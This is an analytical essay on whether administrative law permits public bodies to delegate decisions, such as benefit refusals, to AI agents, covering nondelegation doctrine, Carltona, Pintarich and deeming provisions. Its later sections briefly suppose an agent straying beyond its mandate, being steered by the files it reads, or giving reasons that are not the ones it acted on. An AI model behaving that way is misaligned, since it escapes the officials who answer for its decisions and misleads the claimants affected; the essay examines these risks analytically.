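# What administrative law on automated decisions implies for giving authority to AI agents

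## How public power is delegated, and what an AI agent adds

Administrative law controls how ministries, regulators, benefits offices and other public bodies use their powers. It determines who may take a decision, what that person has to consider, what explanation the people affected can demand, and where they can challenge the decision. Legislators and judges built nearly all of it for human officials. Public bodies have since handed a lot of work to computers, and some now plan to use AI agents, which are general-purpose AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act through software tools. Lawyers disagree about whether a public body may hand over authority along with the work, and on what conditions.

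### From the legislature to the caseworker

A public body generally has only the powers that a statute gives it, whereas a private person may do anything the law does not forbid. A court can set aside anything the body does beyond those powers. A benefits office that stops someone's payment must therefore be able to point to the statutory provision that allows this.

Under an invented Heating Grant Act, the minister must pay £300 each winter to anyone over 66 with an income below £15,000, and may waive repayment of a grant paid by mistake. No minister reads 400,000 claims, so she signs a document that lets officials of a certain grade use these powers or, in some countries, relies on the courts to treat an official's act as her own. Either way, a caseworker in a regional office decides the claim of a Mrs Ahmed. Delegation means that the person to whom the law gives a power authorises someone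 else to use it. The caseworker remains responsible to the minister through the ministry, and the minister answers to the legislature.

In the United States, the constitutional nondelegation doctrine governs the first handover. Congress may not give away its lawmaking power, so a statute that delegates must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide whoever receives the power. This test is easy to pass. Only one statute has ever failed it, in 1935, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court applied it in *FCC v Consumers' Research* and upheld the challenged scheme.

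Under an older rule, a delegate may not delegate further. The usual illustration is *Catlin v Bell*, an English case from 1815. A woman had entrusted a shipment of millinery to the master of a ship, who was to sell it for her in the West Indies. He found no buyers there and passed the goods to somebody else to sell in Caracas, where an earthquake destroyed them. The court ruled against him, although he may well have been trying to get her a sale, because she had placed a "special confidence" in him and he had "no right to hand them over to another person". The American judge Joseph Story later explained that the owner chose one man for his ability and integrity, and had no chance to judge those of a stranger.

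The rule has exceptions. The shipmaster could have passed the job on if the owner had expressly agreed or the custom of the trade allowed it, and he could always pay a porter to carry the boxes, since that took no judgement. Courts brought the rule and its exceptions into public law, where they presume that an official given a statutory power must use it personally unless the statute, expressly or by implication, lets someone else do so. Passing on a delegated power is called subdelegation. Much of the dispute about machines is over whether a computer is more like the porter or the stranger in Caracas.

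### Discretion, and two kinds of review

The porter's exception depends on how much judgement a task needs. Whether Mrs Ahmed is over 66 and has less than £15,000 a year is a question with one right answer, and a caseworker who refuses her when she qualifies has broken the law. Deciding whether to waive repayment involves more judgement. Suppose the office paid a Mr Novak £300 by mistake, he has spent it, and his wife is ill. Two conscientious caseworkers could disagree about whether to ask for the money back, and both would be acting lawfully. This freedom is called discretion, and caseworkers have a duty to use it. A caseworker who refuses every waiver out of habit, without looking at the case, acts unlawfully.

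The border is less clear than the example suggests. Calculating income takes more than arithmetic when someone has to decide whether a gift from a daughter counts.

If Mr Novak asks for a waiver and the office refuses, he may have two ways to challenge the refusal. In judicial review, a court checks whether the decision was lawful. If the judge finds that the caseworker never read Mr Novak's letter about his wife's illness, she sets the refusal aside and sends the case back to the office, which may then read the letter and refuse again. In merits review, a tribunal or a senior official decides the case afresh. That reviewer reads the letter and grants the waiver if they think it is the better outcome.

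Neither works unless someone can find out what happened in the office. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, a history of the American law since 1887, Caputo (2026) argues that outsiders must be able to understand the evidence and reasoning behind a decision and, separately, to identify the official or institution responsible for it. Judges seldom have the expertise to redo a technical decision. According to Caputo, the law therefore came to rely on records, stated reasons and disclosure, which let a court test whether a decision was plausible without deciding whether it was correct. Someone like Mr Novak can get much of this information from a statement of reasons, the account a decision-maker must give of the facts, rules and reasoning behind a decision.

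### Three kinds of system

Public bodies use very different kinds of computer system to make automated decisions, meaning decisions with legal or similar effect that the system makes wholly or in decisive part.

The oldest kind is fixed rules in code. A program compares Mrs Ahmed's age and income with the thresholds, then pays or refuses her claim. The same facts always produce the same result, and anyone who can read the code can find the line that produced a refusal. People do all the legal interpretation before the first claim arrives, when they turn the statute into software. If they get the law wrong, the program repeats their mistake in every case it affects, as happened in Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised unlawful welfare debts by averaging people's yearly income.

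A statistical risk score, by contrast, comes from a model trained on old files. The model gives each new claim a number, say 0.83, as an estimate of the chance that it contains an error or fraud. The Heating Grant Act does not mention such a number. Officials decide how to use it, for instance by investigating every claim above 0.8, and an investigator later makes the formal decision. This makes it hard to tell how much the score affected the outcome, which was one of the problems in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, where the tax authority used a risk model to select families for checks. If Mrs Ahmed asks why she scored 0.83, a truthful explanation has to refer to patterns in other people's files.

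An AI agent chooses the steps it takes to reach a decision. The OECD's definition covers systems that act "with a degree of autonomy, using tools as needed to achieve specific goals" (quoted in Inria Chile, 2026). *Governing with agentic AI*, written by officials from several governments (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026), distinguishes agents from earlier AI tools in that a person sets the goal and the boundaries but does not direct each step.

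In the heating grant office, an official might instruct the agent to process the week's claims under the Act and the ministry's guidance, and give it access to the case files, the tax records and the outgoing mail. The agent reads Mrs Ahmed's file and finds that the income on her form differs from the tax record. It queries the tax database again and finds a one-off pension payment. It then searches the guidance on whether lump sums count as income, finds two conflicting passages, and follows one. That puts her income £200 over the limit, so the agent records a refusal and writes and sends the letter explaining it.

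The agent looked into the lump sum without being told to, and it may take a different route on the next file. In one run it gathered evidence, interpreted a word in a statute, applied the rule and gave reasons, jobs that a human office might divide among a caseworker, a supervisor and a lawyer. It also chose between the two passages of guidance for Mrs Ahmed alone, in a case that had looked rule-bound. With a fixed-rule program, a person would have had to make that choice in advance for everyone.

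Real systems mix the three. An agent can look up a risk score or call an ordinary rules program to do the arithmetic. It can also pass parts of a job to other agents. The OECD working group uses "agentic AI" mainly for groups of co-ordinated agents that divide a task among themselves. Passing work on this way raises almost the same question as the hat-seller's, because the official who chose the first agent may know nothing about the others.

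### How far governments have gone

The most detailed public count comes from the United States, where federal bodies must list their uses of AI every year. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 entries, of which 445 (12.3%) are labelled "high-impact". Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that 41 public bodies contributed and that the total rose 69% from the previous year. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 56 bodies and a rise of 105%. The growth rates differ mainly because GovExec uses a 2024 total of 1,757 entries, while the Brookings percentage implies a little over 2,100.

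Some of the growth comes from changed reporting. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, and its spokeswoman gave that as the reason, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The inventory also includes projects that have not started and others that have ended, but it excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence services. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* puts the number that public bodies have deployed or piloted at 1,818. Each project is one entry, regardless of how many people it affects.

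The high-impact label also deserves some suspicion. In 2024 the equivalent labels covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, but now the AI's output has to be "the principal basis" for it. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the two years and found 32 that had lost their label, over half of them on the ground that the AI was not the principal basis of a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that it is often hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis, and much easier to tell whether it is part of the decision process at all. She has a point, and agents make the principal basis even harder to identify. If an agent assembles the file, recommends a refusal and drafts the letter, and a caseworker clicks "approve", a public body could argue that the caseworker was the principal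 basis.

A use can be labelled high-impact without a machine deciding anyone's entitlement. Veterans Affairs accounts for 215 of the 445 high-impact uses, including summaries of clinical data and a voice system for call centres. High-impact uses should come with documentation of testing, monitoring and appeals, but Brookings found that more than 85% of those already in operation lack some of the required information on how the public body manages the risks.

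Data from other countries are older but show a similar pattern. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) draws on a survey that covers 2023 and 2024 and has no figures for the United States or Germany. Of 36 member governments, 35 used AI somewhere and 27 used it in public services. They were careful with generative AI and mostly used it to help staff search, draft and summarise. Controls were less common. Of the 36 governments, 14 required a risk assessment before deployment, 11 audited systems afterwards, and 8 had a way for citizens to give feedback or complain.

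There is little evidence on AI agents specifically, and most of it concerns plans. The boldest is the United Arab Emirates' plan to move half of all government operations, services and tasks to agents within two years. More than 100 federal officials attended a workshop in August 2026 to begin the move, according to *UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations* (ANI, 2026). By November the government had signed up 17 partners, according to Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap*. The plan sets a target but provides little evidence of what agents do there today.

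A case from Kansas comes closer to a decision about a person's money. The state's labor department handles unemployment claims with a rebuilt computer system that does the "auto-adjudication", while staff take the cases that need judgement. PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026) presents this as part of a move to agentic AI. But the description also fits a system of fixed rules written in code, which would be enough for simple claims.

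At the US Agriculture Department, staff cuts are creating pressure to use AI without a human in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the department, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" because "we just don't have the resources anymore" (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). Rojas wants AI tools to do the work and report back. He would let agents run without a person only with minimal privileges, on closely monitored networks and under a good risk management framework. These conditions address security but leave open who would hold the legal power to decide. At the same event, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection favoured keeping humans in the loop.

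Australia has written rules for agents. On 4 June 2026 its Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which advises the government on technology, announced that it was adding to the national technical standard for AI a section on agents, which provides for staff to pause or stop a system if risks emerge. Public bodies must also make a person accountable for what agents decide, and the agency extends this to decisions that agents make autonomously over many steps. The rules are written as if agents will make decisions, but a technical standard cannot give them the legal power to do so, and a court would still ask which statute gave them that power.

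None of these cases documents an agent refusing someone a benefit with no official involved. There are reasons to expect this, though, including growing demand from people who use AI to write their applications, complaints and appeals. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 potential cases of AI driving a surge in demand on a public service, across 11 jurisdictions. They note that some German social courts saw caseloads rise 55% in 2025 and largely blamed AI-generated claims. An office with more mail and fewer staff has an obvious motive to let an agent answer.

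### Four views and five questions

There are four main views on whether the law should allow that. The first is that a machine is a lawful tool of the official who uses it, so its output counts as the official's own decision. The second is that public power belongs to the people the law names, and only a statute can let a machine decide in their place. The third is that people affected by a decision are entitled to a human decision-maker when something important is at stake. The fourth is that who or what decides matters less than whether the procedure is sound and somebody audits the results.

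These are partly disagreements of principle, which no experiment will settle. But each view also leans on beliefs about how machines and institutions behave, and the four part ways on five questions that evidence can help to answer:

1. Can individual appeals stop a system that is wrong in thousands of cases?
2. When a system is harsh, do the officials and judges around it correct it?
3. Do human reviewers catch a machine's errors?
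4. Are the reasons an AI gives for a decision the reasons it acted on?
5. Will an AI agent keep to a limited mandate, that is, to the tasks, powers and limits its institution gave it?

Anyone who sees the machine as the official's tool needs fairly good answers to the third and fifth questions, because an official who can neither spot the tool's mistakes nor keep it to its task is hardly making the decision. A right to a human decision-maker is worth much less if humans approve the machine's answers without checking them, or if they are just as harsh when they decide without it. Those who would rely on procedure need appeals that work and true reasons for decisions. A legislature that authorises an agent to decide heating grants is relying on it not to start deciding other matters.

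## The view that a machine is a lawful tool of the official who uses it

A caseworker who adds up a claimant's income on a calculator has not delegated any power to it. She chose to use it, she can check the sum, and she makes the decision. People who see machines as tools think the same reasoning covers a risk model and perhaps an AI agent. If they are right, the official keeps the power, so a public body needs no new statute before it automates.

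This view matters a great deal in the United States. Sharkey and Barrena Hyneman (2026), in *United States*, found no national legislation that sets out a legal basis for public bodies' use of AI, although presidents have pressed those bodies to adopt it through orders and memoranda. A President can order officials to use AI but cannot expand the powers a statute gives them. The AI uses listed in the federal inventory therefore depend largely on older law about delegation, which permits more in some places than in others.

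### How much power Congress may give away

The modern test comes from a dispute over the import duty on barium dioxide. Congress had told the President to adjust duties to even out the difference between American and foreign production costs. An importer, J.W. Hampton, Jr., & Co., objected that only Congress could set a tax. In 1928 the Supreme Court upheld the statute because this instruction, which was close to a formula, gave the President an "intelligible principle" to follow.

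In 1935 the Court struck down two parts of the National Industrial Recovery Act, a New Deal statute. The part at issue in *Panama Refining v Ryan* let the President ban certain shipments of oil but gave no criterion for when to do so. The part at issue in *Schechter Poultry* let him approve "codes of fair competition" for entire industries, including the live poultry trade, with little guidance beyond a general wish to revive the economy. Justice Cardozo called this second power "delegation running riot".

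Judges before the New Deal regularly announced the nondelegation principle but rarely enforced it, according to *The Myth of the Nondelegation Doctrine*, Whittington and Iuliano's study of more than 2,000 state and federal challenges brought before 1940. Lawyers often describe this period as one of strict enforcement, but the record gives little support to the hope that a return to the old doctrine would keep machines out of government.

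*Whitman v American Trucking* (2001) shows how little guidance Congress has to give an agency. The Court accepted a statute that told the Environmental Protection Agency to set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health". It added that Congress must give more guidance for a power that affects the whole economy than for a narrow technical one, such as defining a "country elevator" for grain. The Court also rejected a lower court's idea that an agency could fix an overly vague statute by interpreting its own powers more strictly, because the guiding principle has to come from Congress.

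The Supreme Court nearly revived the doctrine in *Gundy v United States* (2019), which concerned a law that let the Attorney General decide how registration rules applied to sex offenders convicted before it passed. Five of the eight justices who took part upheld the law. Justice Gorsuch, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Thomas, dissented. He would have allowed Congress to leave details and fact-finding to the executive, but not to give the country's chief prosecutor "the power to write his own criminal code". Justice Alito voted with the majority but offered to reconsider the doctrine if enough colleagues would join him. Justice Kavanaugh, who had not taken part, later praised the dissent. Milner, in *Into the Multiverse*, counted five justices willing to reconsider the doctrine and expected them to do so within two or three years.

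Roberts and Kavanaugh voted the other way in the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The case concerned a fund, paid for by telecommunications companies, that subsidises phone and internet service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The statute sets no rate or cap, and requires the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect what is "sufficient". The challengers argued that Congress had to set a numerical limit. Justice Kagan, writing for six justices, replied that a word can set a maximum as well as a minimum. If you ask a friend to order sufficient food for five people and 500 pizzas arrive, the friend has not done what you asked. A numerical cap, on the other hand, may limit almost nothing, since Congress could satisfy the challengers by setting it at $5 trillion.

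So the nondelegation doctrine is a weak obstacle to automated decisions, and largely irrelevant to someone like Mrs Ahmed. An American version of the Heating Grant Act, with its fixed age and income limits, would pass even Gorsuch's test, whether clerks or computers ran the scheme. The law is stricter on the separate question of who may use a power once a public body has it.

### Subordinates, outsiders and advisers

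A federal public body can delegate its powers to its own staff more easily than to outsiders. The leading case is *US Telecom Association v FCC*, which the federal appeals court in Washington decided in 2004. The FCC had to decide when established phone companies must lease parts of their networks to rivals, and it left much of that decision to state regulators. The court presumed that Congress lets an official subdelegate to subordinates unless there is evidence to the contrary. It presumed the opposite for outsiders, so the public body has to show that Congress authorized the delegation. The judges worried that it would become unclear who was responsible and that outsiders would not share the FCC's national perspective. The FCC could still collect facts and advice from outsiders, but it had to make the decision itself and could not automatically approve theirs.

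The US Constitution also limits giving power to private parties. In *Carter v Carter Coal* (1936), Congress had let some coal producers set working hours and minimum wages for the rest of the industry. The Supreme Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form", because the producers' interests were often opposed to those of the firms they would bind. Congress then created a scheme in which boards of coal companies only proposed minimum prices, which a public body could approve, reject or change. The Court upheld it in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v Adkins* (1940).

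The 2025 case raised the issue again, because a private company prepares the figures used to set the phone subsidy fund's charge. The Universal Service Administrative Company, a non-profit owned by an association of carriers, forecasts the fund's costs for the next quarter and adds up the carriers' own revenue forecasts. The FCC divides the costs by the revenue to get the share of expected revenue that each carrier owes, which was 25.2% for the first quarter of 2022. The challengers complained that the FCC approved the company's figures almost automatically. The Supreme Court found it enough that the figures could not take effect without the FCC's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

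Kagan reasonably argued that a high approval rate need not mean the FCC lacks control over the company. Staff at the two bodies might resolve disagreements before the company submits anything, or the company's task might be so narrow that there is little to disagree about. The FCC also has other means of control. It appoints the board, approves the budget and forbids the company to make policy, and anyone aggrieved by the company's actions can have the FCC review them afresh. When the rules are unclear, the company must ask the FCC instead of deciding for itself what they mean.

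This ruling supports the tool view more than any other recent one. If a private company may prepare decisions that a public body nearly always accepts, it is hard to see why a computer may not. A caseworker who approves 99 of every 100 recommendations from an agent could say that they had no effect until she approved them. But the ruling was about the Constitution, so it did not overturn the warning about rubber stamps in *US Telecom*, which was based on a statute and whom Congress had trusted to decide. And the imaginary agent that refused Mrs Ahmed chose between two conflicting passages of guidance, which the company is not allowed to do.

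### Coglianese and Lehr's case for the algorithm

All of these cases assume that the recipient of power is a person or an organisation. Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, were among the first to consider giving power to a machine-learning algorithm, the kind of program that produces risk scores. They discussed more ambitious uses than heating grants, including one in which officials would list the possible versions of a regulation and build a simulation of the market, and the system would choose the best version and issue it automatically. They concluded that even this could be lawful.

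Coglianese and Lehr point out that a learning algorithm needs an objective function, a formula that scores each possible result, so that the program can search for results that score better. Officials have to write or approve this formula before the system can do anything. Courts have accepted instructions as loose as acting in the "public interest", and Coglianese and Lehr reason that a goal precise enough for a computer to calculate must be at least as intelligible. They also expect that a Congress which deliberately authorised machine decisions would think about what the machine's goal should be.

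Coglianese and Lehr argue that courts should not treat the machine like the coal producers, because an algorithm has no business of its own to protect and optimises what officials tell it to. Officials can reject its output, rewrite the formula or "pull the plug". Coglianese and Lehr admit that nobody can supervise a very fast system in real time, but they think the power to correct it afterwards will usually be enough.

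They also compare algorithms to measuring instruments. Food officials who use a thermometer to work out how cold to keep fish have not handed their powers to it. In *Prometheus Radio Project v FCC* (2004), an appeals court let the FCC use audience measurements from a private firm, Arbitron, to apply limits on radio station ownership, because the FCC still decided whether a combination of stations served the public interest. By the same reasoning, they think a statute that gives a power to "the Secretary" does not rule out algorithms, since Secretaries have always used instruments and aides and can overrule both.

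The comparison with instruments is the least convincing part of the argument. Arbitron counted listeners, while the FCC decided how much concentration was too much. A system that selects and issues a regulation does both jobs. In the heating grant office, a program that adds up Mrs Ahmed's income is like a thermometer, but an agent that decides whether her lump sum counts as income is making a judgment that another measurement could not settle.

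Part of the argument is also out of date. In 2017 courts still deferred to a public body's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, under the *Chevron* doctrine. Coglianese and Lehr found it hard to imagine a court rejecting a reading that allowed machine learning, though they warned that the rules on deference might change. The Supreme Court abandoned *Chevron* in 2024, and judges now decide for themselves whether a statute that names "the Secretary" allows the use of a machine.

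A challenger might also invoke the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, the Supreme Court requires clear authorisation from Congress before it lets a public body make decisions of vast economic and political significance (Eskridge and Rao, *Article I, Section 1*). The Court has used it against a Covid rule for employers, an environmental regulation and the cancellation of student loans. Those cases were about what a public body may do, and choosing software looks more like a staffing decision. Handing a whole national benefits system to AI agents might be different, but no case settles this.

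### Whether better decisions need less authority

Coglianese's later work puts more weight on how badly people decide. Coglianese and Lai (2022) argue in *Assessing Automated Administration* that we should compare algorithms with real officials, who get tired, forget things and favour evidence that fits what they already believe. In the United States, the outcome of a disability benefits claim depends a good deal on which official handles it. A single algorithm could treat like cases alike across the country, and its owner could correct an error once instead of retraining thousands of staff.

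They cite one study that estimated an algorithm advising on bail could cut the jailing of defendants by up to 42% with no increase in crime. Another estimated that environmental regulators could identify up to 600% more water pollution violators if they let an algorithm choose which plants to inspect.

Both figures are estimates of what would happen if officials used the algorithms, and both involve predictions that can be checked. A released defendant commits another crime or doesn't, and an inspector can test the water. No later event or test can show whether a pension lump sum was income under the Heating Grant Act, because that depends on what the Act means. Deciding cases uniformly also means repeating any mistake across many of them, as in Robodebt. Coglianese and Lai sensibly want administrators to compare a particular tool with the existing process for a particular task, and they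 do not claim that machines always do better.

But being good at a task does not give anyone the authority to do it. The stranger in Caracas may have been a better hat-seller than the shipmaster, but the owner would still have won her case because she had not chosen the stranger. Evidence that a machine is more accurate gives Congress a good reason to authorise it and can help an official show that using it was a rational choice, but a court cannot use that evidence to determine whom the existing statute empowers.

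### Objectives and prompts as intelligible principles

An example helps in examining Coglianese and Lehr's step from mathematical precision to legal intelligibility. A model estimates the probability *p* that a claimant qualifies for a heating grant, and the office wants to minimize the expected harm from mistakes. Someone has to decide how bad a wrongful refusal is compared with a wrongful payment, a ratio *r*. If a wrongful payment counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 1 − *p* from paying and *r* × *p* from refusing. The office should refuse whenever *p* is below 1/(1 + *r*).

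If the two mistakes are equally bad, *r* is 1 and the office refuses everyone who scores below 0.5. If a wrongful refusal is three times as bad, *r* is 3 and the threshold drops to 0.25. A pensioner with a score of 0.4 gets nothing under the first setting and £300 under the second. Both objectives are exact, but the choice between them is a policy about whether pensioners or taxpayers should bear the risk of error, and the Act has no provision on it. Kagan's $5 trillion example also shows that numbers can be precise without giving any guidance.

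It also matters who picked the ratio. In *Whitman* the Court refused to let a regulator supply the principle that Congress had left out, and a formula from the regulator's data scientists could hardly supply it either. The constitutional argument therefore has to rest on the statute, and the objective function adds little to it. Coglianese and Lehr's conclusion can still stand, because nearly every statute passes the nondelegation test. But a written objective seems more valuable for letting a judge check whether the formula matches the Act, which is much harder to do with a caseworker's private sense of how strict to be.

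The office usually does not write an AI agent's objective. A company trained the underlying model, with objectives that the company chose, before the office bought access to it. The official contributes a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language such as "process this week's claims under the Act and the ministry's guidance". The wording of this prompt might satisfy the Supreme Court, which looks for a "general policy" and "boundaries", because the Act it refers to supplies both. Ordinary words can be enough, as the Court accepted "sufficient" for a charge worth billions of dollars a year.

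But the justices read "sufficient" together with the rest of the statute and the history of the programme, and the FCC's staff have a legal duty to follow that reading. The heating grant official has no such assurance about how the agent will read "the ministry's guidance" when the guidance contradicts itself. The model's training and the text of the letters and files that the agent opens can also lead it to depart from the prompt. Experiments are needed to find out whether agents keep to their instructions under those conditions, because case law cannot show this.

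Another difference from the systems of 2017 is that an agent with access to the tax records and the outgoing mail has no fixed menu of possible rules. Officials who gave an algorithm such a menu knew every answer it could return. With an agent, the official has less control beforehand, so more depends on her approval afterwards.

### A company's agent

Software that a public body buys from a company might count as the official's tool or as a private delegate. Coglianese and Lai think that the rule against private delegation should raise little concern about algorithms that private firms design and operate. Courts distrust private decision-makers because they may serve their own interests, but an algorithm pursues the objectives that its operators define, so it poses no risk of corruption as long as the operators act responsibly and public officials oversee them.

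This works well for a model that a contractor builds to a ministry's specification and the ministry then runs itself. It works less well for a general-purpose agent on the company's own servers, which the company can retrain or update while thousands of other customers use it. The company has interests, even if the machine has none. If a competition regulator used an agent to sort complaints, and one complaint concerned the company that made the agent, a judge could think of the coal producers even if nobody had tampered with anything. The supplier has no stake in whether Mrs Ahmed gets her £300, but if it charges by the claim, it has a stake in how long the agent spends on hers.

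A careful office could copy most of the controls that saved the phone subsidy scheme. It could require the agent to stop and ask whenever the guidance is unclear, offer anyone the agent would refuse a fresh decision by an official, and hold every letter until somebody approves it. An American court would probably accept that arrangement, reasoning that the company and its agent only advise.

If the agent sends the refusals itself, *Consumers' Research* offers little support for the scheme, because the Supreme Court relied on the FCC having the final say. A defender of the scheme then has to argue that the agent is an instrument the official uses, like a thermometer, and not a delegate. This argument has some logic, since software cannot hold legal powers and so nobody can delegate to it. But if the official never considered the claim and the software could not decide it, it is hard to say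 who did. Some legislatures avoid this problem with a deeming provision, a clause that treats a computer's output as the decision of a named official, but Congress has not passed a general one.

### Who answers after *Trump v Slaughter*

On the tool view, the official who uses the machine answers for the result, so it matters whom that official answers to. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court changed whom officials answer to in a large part of the federal government. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, under a statute that let him remove commissioners only for specified causes. The Court held six to three that Congress could not restrict him in this way, and overruled its 1935 precedent *Humphrey's Executor*. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes Chief Justice Roberts's reasoning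 that the commission exercises executive power and "must therefore be controlled by the Chief Executive".

Roberts argued that officials are answerable because the President can dismiss them. Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers* quotes a passage saying that this power keeps them "accountable to the President, and the President to the people". He accepted that some offices fall outside the rule, such as the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

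This makes the tool view tidier, because if the trade commission used an agent to decide cases, responsibility would now extend through the commissioners to the President. Previously, it would have stopped with the commissioners, whom the President could not dismiss over a disagreement about policy. Kavanaugh anticipated this change in 2025, when he wrote that powers given to executive officials are in effect given to the President.

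But instructions also pass down this chain. A President who wants a stricter reading of a rule now depends on a large staff to apply it, some of whom will delay or consult a lawyer first. With agents, changing one prompt could affect every open case the same day. Courts could still strike down an unlawful instruction, but *Slaughter* removed job protection for commissioners who might have refused to pass it on, and agents would reduce the number of staff who might have questioned it.

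Dismissal also makes people accountable only if they would mind losing their jobs. A public body can switch off an agent without notice, cause or a hearing, so an agent is easier to remove than any commissioner. But removing it deters nobody unless the official who put it to work also faces consequences, and it is fair to blame her only if she could have known what it was doing. If one official approved all 400,000 heating grant claims herself and worked 1,700 hours a year, she would have about 15 seconds for each. So brief a review may be constitutional under *Consumers' Research*, but a court could well decide that Congress did not mean the official named in the Act to work this way.

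## The view that only a statute can let a machine decide

The Heating Grant Act gives its powers to the minister and does not mention software. Some lawyers therefore think that, until the legislature amends the Act, a person has to decide whether Mrs Ahmed gets her £300. They accept that a caseworker may use a calculator, but they object to a system making the decision itself, because the legislature chose who should hold the power and officials may not change that choice to save money.

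A legislature can pass laws that let computers decide, one kind of decision at a time. It might let a program refuse claims from anyone under 66, leave decisions about waiving repayments to human officials, and require every letter to disclose that a computer produced it. If officials instead treat the machine as their tool, they can make all these choices internally, and claimants may never hear about them.

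One reply is that a caseworker already decides Mrs Ahmed's claim in place of the minister. If courts accept that, they might accept a computer in place of the caseworker.

### Officials who act as the minister

British courts let a caseworker decide on a minister's behalf because of *Carltona*, a 1943 case. The government had requisitioned a company's factory for the war effort. The power to do so belonged in practice to a minister, but a civil servant had made the decision and signed the letter. The company argued that the right person had never considered the matter. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument, and Lord Greene pointed out that ministers could not personally carry out all their statutory duties. An official's decision therefore counts as the minister's own, and the minister answers for it in Parliament.

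Illingworth stresses in an essay on ministers and algorithms that, on this reasoning, nobody has delegated anything. Francis Taylor Building (2020), a set of barristers' chambers, quotes a later judgment that describes "devolution to the official as the alter ego of the minister". The rule against delegation that applied to the shipmaster in *Catlin v Bell* therefore does not apply to the caseworker.

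A statute can take this freedom away. In 1973 a junior minister signed an order to detain Gerry Adams, the Irish republican politician, without trial. The legislation distinguished making such an order from signing it, and allowed junior ministers only to sign. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the Secretary of State should have considered the case personally, and it quashed Adams's convictions for trying to escape. In *Escape from Carltona*, Daly finds nothing unusual in this, since courts in several countries have long let statutory wording displace the principle.

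Part of Lord Greene's reasoning applies well to software. An office with 400,000 claims needs computers as much as a wartime minister needed civil servants. A minister could also answer to Parliament for choosing a bad program, much as Lord Greene expected ministers to answer for giving important work to someone too junior.

But the caseworker's decision counts as the minister's because the caseworker read the file and reached a conclusion. If a program reaches no conclusion in the legal sense, there is no decision to attribute to the minister. If the program is only the caseworker's instrument, the caseworker has to make the decision herself, and a court may ask what she did in the 15 seconds she spent on it.

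### Whether a decision needs a mind

The Federal Court of Australia faced this problem on appeal in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Mr Pintarich owed about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest for late payment, according to HWL Ebsworth's *The ATO and when a Decision is not a Decision* (2018). He asked the tax office to waive the interest. As Sladen Legal's *Decisions, decisions, decisions* recounts, an officer with delegated power entered information into a computer template, which produced a letter dated 8 December 2014. The letter offered to accept a lump sum by the end of January. Mr Pintarich paid it, but the tax office later told him he still owed the interest.

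The majority, Justices Moshinsky and Derrington, accepted that a natural reading of the letter favoured Mr Pintarich but ruled against him. AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) sets out their two-part test: someone must go through a mental process of reaching a conclusion, and there must be an outward sign of that conclusion. The letter was an outward sign, but no official had concluded that the interest should be waived, so in the majority's view the tax office had made no decision to waive it.

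Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static" when computers already make many decisions without human thought. He argued that a public body that sends someone what looks like a decision should not be able to disown it because a machine generated the text.

*Pintarich* gives the statutory view some of its best support. If a decision needs a human mind, an official cannot make one by switching on a program, and only the legislature can change that. But the case is also awkward for this view, because the requirement let the tax office avoid being bound by its own computer's output, at the taxpayer's expense.

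If an agent refuses Mrs Ahmed's claim and no official looks at it, then under the majority's test the office may not have made a decision. Her claim would still be open, and a court could order the office to deal with it. But a tribunal with power to review "decisions" might have nothing to review, and she would have to work out which of these applied to a letter that looks like any other refusal. The case is only a rough guide here, because it concerned a template letter filled in by an officer, not a system designed to decide on its own.

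*Computer says "no"*, a survey of the subject by the Australian barrister Hogan-Doran, also identifies authority and reviewability as hard questions when a human isn't the one deciding. Huggins (2021) adds that code and statutes work by different logics, and that some systems are too opaque for the usual legal tests. Judges could adapt the tests case by case, as Justice Kerr wanted, but a legislature can adapt them before anyone loses money.

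### Two ways to write the permission

Australia's usual method is the deeming provision. Section 495A, added to the Migration Act in 2001, lets the immigration minister arrange for computer programs under the minister's control to make certain decisions, and treats the minister as having made them. A companion section lets the minister replace some of these decisions with ones more favourable to the applicant. The deeming provision removes the difficulty in *Pintarich* because the decision no longer depends on a mental process. The applicant has a decision to appeal against and an identified decision-maker.

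Germany instead limits which decisions a machine can make. Under section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, a public body may fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it. The decision must also involve neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment", which is an official's freedom to judge whether a vague standard applies. A provision under section 35a could therefore let a program check Mrs Ahmed's age, but not decide whether to waive Mr Novak's repayment.

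The German rule is narrower than it looks because it covers only decisions made without human involvement. If a caseworker clicks "approve", the rule doesn't apply. Taxes and social benefits, where most mass decisions occur, have separate codes. The social benefits code allows full automation unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case, and requires the office to consider relevant facts from the claimant that the automatic process would miss.

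A ban on automated discretion is also an imperfect limit on an AI agent. Whether Mrs Ahmed's pension lump sum counts as income is a question of law, which a court would treat as having one right answer. The ban would therefore let the agent decide it, even though a fixed-rule program could not have done this step.

### What Australia learned from Robodebt

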